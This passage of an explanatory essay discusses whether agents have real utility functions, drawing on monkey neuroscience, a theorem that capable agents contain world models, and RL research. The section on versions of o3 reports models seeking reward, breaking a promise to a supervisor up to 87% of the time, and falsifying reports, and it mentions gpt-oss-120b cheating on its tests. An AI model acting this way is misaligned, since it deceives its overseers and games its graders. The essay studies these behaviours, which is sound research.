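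In other runs, where predictions could not evolve, taste correlated positively with fitness when the creatures underestimated the action and negatively when they overestimated it, but both correlations were tiny, at about 0.012 in size. Like the model it is based on, the simulation begins with creatures that already act on utilities, so it cannot explain why creatures have utilities.

### Value in the brain

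Robson and Samuelson's case for substantive utility rests on evidence from neuroscience, which Robson and Robalino review. In 2014 William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz offered two monkeys choices between a gamble for juice and a guaranteed amount of juice. They found the guaranteed amount that each monkey treated as equal to each gamble, and used these amounts to work out the monkey's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which was S-shaped. The function also predicted choices involving gambles they had not used to construct it.

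They then gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain. The firing rates varied with the amount of juice in much the same way as the utilities. An observer could have inferred the utilities from the monkeys' choices alone, but the recordings connect the utilities to a physical quantity, the firing rate of these neurons.

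In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad had monkeys choose between different juices, and found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, whose firing tracked the value of the chosen juice, whichever kind it was. The experiment used only juice, so it does not show that different goods share a scale. Robson and Robalino also cite a survey by Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, who describe similar brain circuits for pleasures as different as food and music. A common scale would let an animal compare a familiar option with a new one.

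It is harder to establish whether these signals drive choice. Schultz thinks that dopamine's main role is in learning, while Berridge thinks it reflects wanting. If Schultz is right, the signal might strengthen a habit that the animal later follows without consulting any value. The evidence is stronger for signals in the orbitofrontal cortex. In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues changed monkeys' choices by electrically stimulating that area, in some cases by raising the apparent value of a particular offer.

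Monkeys therefore probably have something like substantive utility for some choices. The recordings cannot show that selection favoured it over other mechanisms, since nobody can compare these monkeys with ancestors that chose differently. Fruit flies and sea snails also have dopamine, which suggests that the system is very old. But dopamine does many other jobs, so we cannot tell from its age when animals began to compare values.

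An inner utility may also behave unlike the fixed function of decision theory. Robson and Robalino describe a model in which the brain perceives outcomes imprecisely. It divides a range of outcomes from 0 to 1 into intervals, and has to guess between two outcomes that fall into the same one. With N thresholds between the intervals, the chance of a mistake is lowest when outcomes are equally likely to land in each interval, and it is then

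(N + 1) × ½ × (1/(N + 1))² = 1/(2(N + 1))

With nine thresholds and outcomes spread evenly across the range, the chance of a mistake is 5 per cent. If a drought then confines the outcomes to the bottom fifth of the range, only one of the nine thresholds still separates possible outcomes, and the chance of a mistake rises to 25 per cent. It returns to 5 per cent if the thresholds move down to where the outcomes now are. Robson and Robalino report a proof that a simple rule can achieve this approximately: whenever an outcome lands in an interval, the thresholds on either side move slightly closer together.

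As the number of thresholds grows, the utility of an outcome approaches the share of outcomes that fall below it. If half of an animal's harvests are below 5 berries, 5 berries have a utility of 0.5. If conditions change so that 90 per cent of harvests are below 5, the utility of 5 berries rises to 0.9. An animal that used the same scale to choose among gambles, and was once indifferent between 5 berries and an even chance of 0 or 10, would now much prefer the 5. Evidence that utility is real and adapts in this way would count against the claim that selection gives each animal one fixed utility function.

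### What capable agents must contain

Researchers can alter and retrain an AI system, so they can investigate questions about mechanism that are hard to settle in animals. They can also prove what a mechanism must contain. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind, which Nayebi later extended to agents that do well only on average.

Their agent acts in an environment with finitely many states, all of which it can observe and reach. Someone gives it a goal made up of as many as n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that any given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

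√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7, n is 101 and δ is 0.05, the error is at most 0.067. The limit is about the same, 0.065, for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 1,001 steps. But if every goal depends only on the immediate result of the agent's next action, its choices need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct an agent with only such goals that acts optimally whatever the probabilities are.

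They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error. *General agents contain world models* covers only environments the agent can fully observe, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partly hidden ones.

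Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, and impose none of the axioms of rationality. But their theorem is about the information in the agent's policy, not how the agent uses it. Both a planner and an enormous lookup table with a good response to every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, so even this result does not identify the mechanism that produces the agent's behaviour.

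Neither Richens and colleagues nor Nayebi proves anything similar for utility functions. Their agents are given goals, as a taxi driver is given an address. A driver's ability to reach any address shows that he knows the city, but not that he wants to go anywhere in particular. Inferring a goal from behaviour is also harder than inferring a world model, because every policy fits some utility function. Richens and colleagues note that this is true even of a random policy.

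Some researchers look for a world model in a neural network by changing its internal representations and checking whether its behaviour adapts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues also warn that this may be circular, because requiring such consistency practically assumes a causal world model from the start. An experimenter looking for a utility function would have to avoid the same mistake.

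### Reward-seeking in versions of o3

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores an AI system's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One model might write good code because users want it, and another because the grader rewards it. As long as the grader rewards what users want, the two behave alike, as the finches did on familiar mornings.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believe. They trained copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe these preferences but not how AI systems respond to them, so the models have no described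 behaviour to imitate. If a model's style follows the grader's preference in both cases, its behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader.

The disagreement between the two parties is important. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it, so a change of style could have been an attempt to please any of the parties.

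They tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it mostly identified the right party, though models trained to please users often appeared to favour the grader. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one RL run without safety training. For each version, they trained 36 separate copies, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, and two directions of disagreement. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

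A further experiment set honesty against completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its work only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing tasks | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

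In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The odds of breaking the promise were higher when the grader rewarded task completion, about twice as high for the early version and nearly 70 times as high for the late version. A similar gap appeared in a second test, in which the model had a reason to falsify reports.

This is good evidence that training changed the mechanism behind the behaviour, but it comes from one training run, and the increase was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also studied gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, after training had taught it to cheat on its tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference in one feature of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

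Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, and they treat it as a matter of degree that can vary with the task. Their method does not assume that the model maximises anything. A model could score highly by following the rule "do what the grader wants", without ranking outcomes or weighing probabilities. To test whether it maximises expected reward, an experimenter would also have to vary the size and probability of the reward and check whether the model's choices followed their product.

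### What varied training favours

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues study why some traits become more common during RL. They developed a quantitative framework for the pressures behind these changes, called trait selection decomposition, and tested it on several training set-ups. They argue that developers need to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits in order to address the cause. The framework does not assume a maximiser, because a trait need not involve a utility function.

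The competition here may be between parts of agents rather than whole agents. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes a definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Such patterns can gain or lose influence through selection. Two patterns that lead to equally good actions today may still improve at different rates with training.

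One such pressure may come from variety in the training tasks, which could favour strategies that work across many of them, such as seeking reward. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 1,000 rounds of training, divided equally among several kinds of task. It can learn a separate trick for each kind, which succeeds with probability m/(m + 50) after m rounds on that kind of task. Alternatively, it can learn to work out what the grader wants. This skill carries over completely between tasks and succeeds with probability 0.9m/(m + 200) after m rounds in total. By the end of training, the general skill succeeds 75 per cent of the time, however many kinds of task there are. The separate tricks succeed 95 per cent of the time with one kind of task, 80 per cent with five, 67 per cent with ten and 29 per cent with fifty.

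*Physics of RL* develops a fuller model in which attempts that involve reasoning about reward compete with attempts that rely on local skills, under equations much like the replicator equation. Either approach can eventually reach perfect performance, and in the limiting case a model memorises a table of good actions. If reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as local skills, more varied training favours it. The rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to win.

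The argument depends largely on the assumption about transfer. As a commenter on *Physics of RL* points out, arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, but being good at arithmetic does not mean that a model seeks reward. Varied training could favour general knowledge and skills without favouring any single goal.

Reward-seeking also has to be present before reinforcement learning can make it more common. Language models first learn from text by people, who often write about pleasing examiners and employers, so a model may have picked up this reasoning before any grader scored its work. Reinforcement learning could then explain why reward-seeking spread, but the reward-seeking would have come partly from writers who already had goals.
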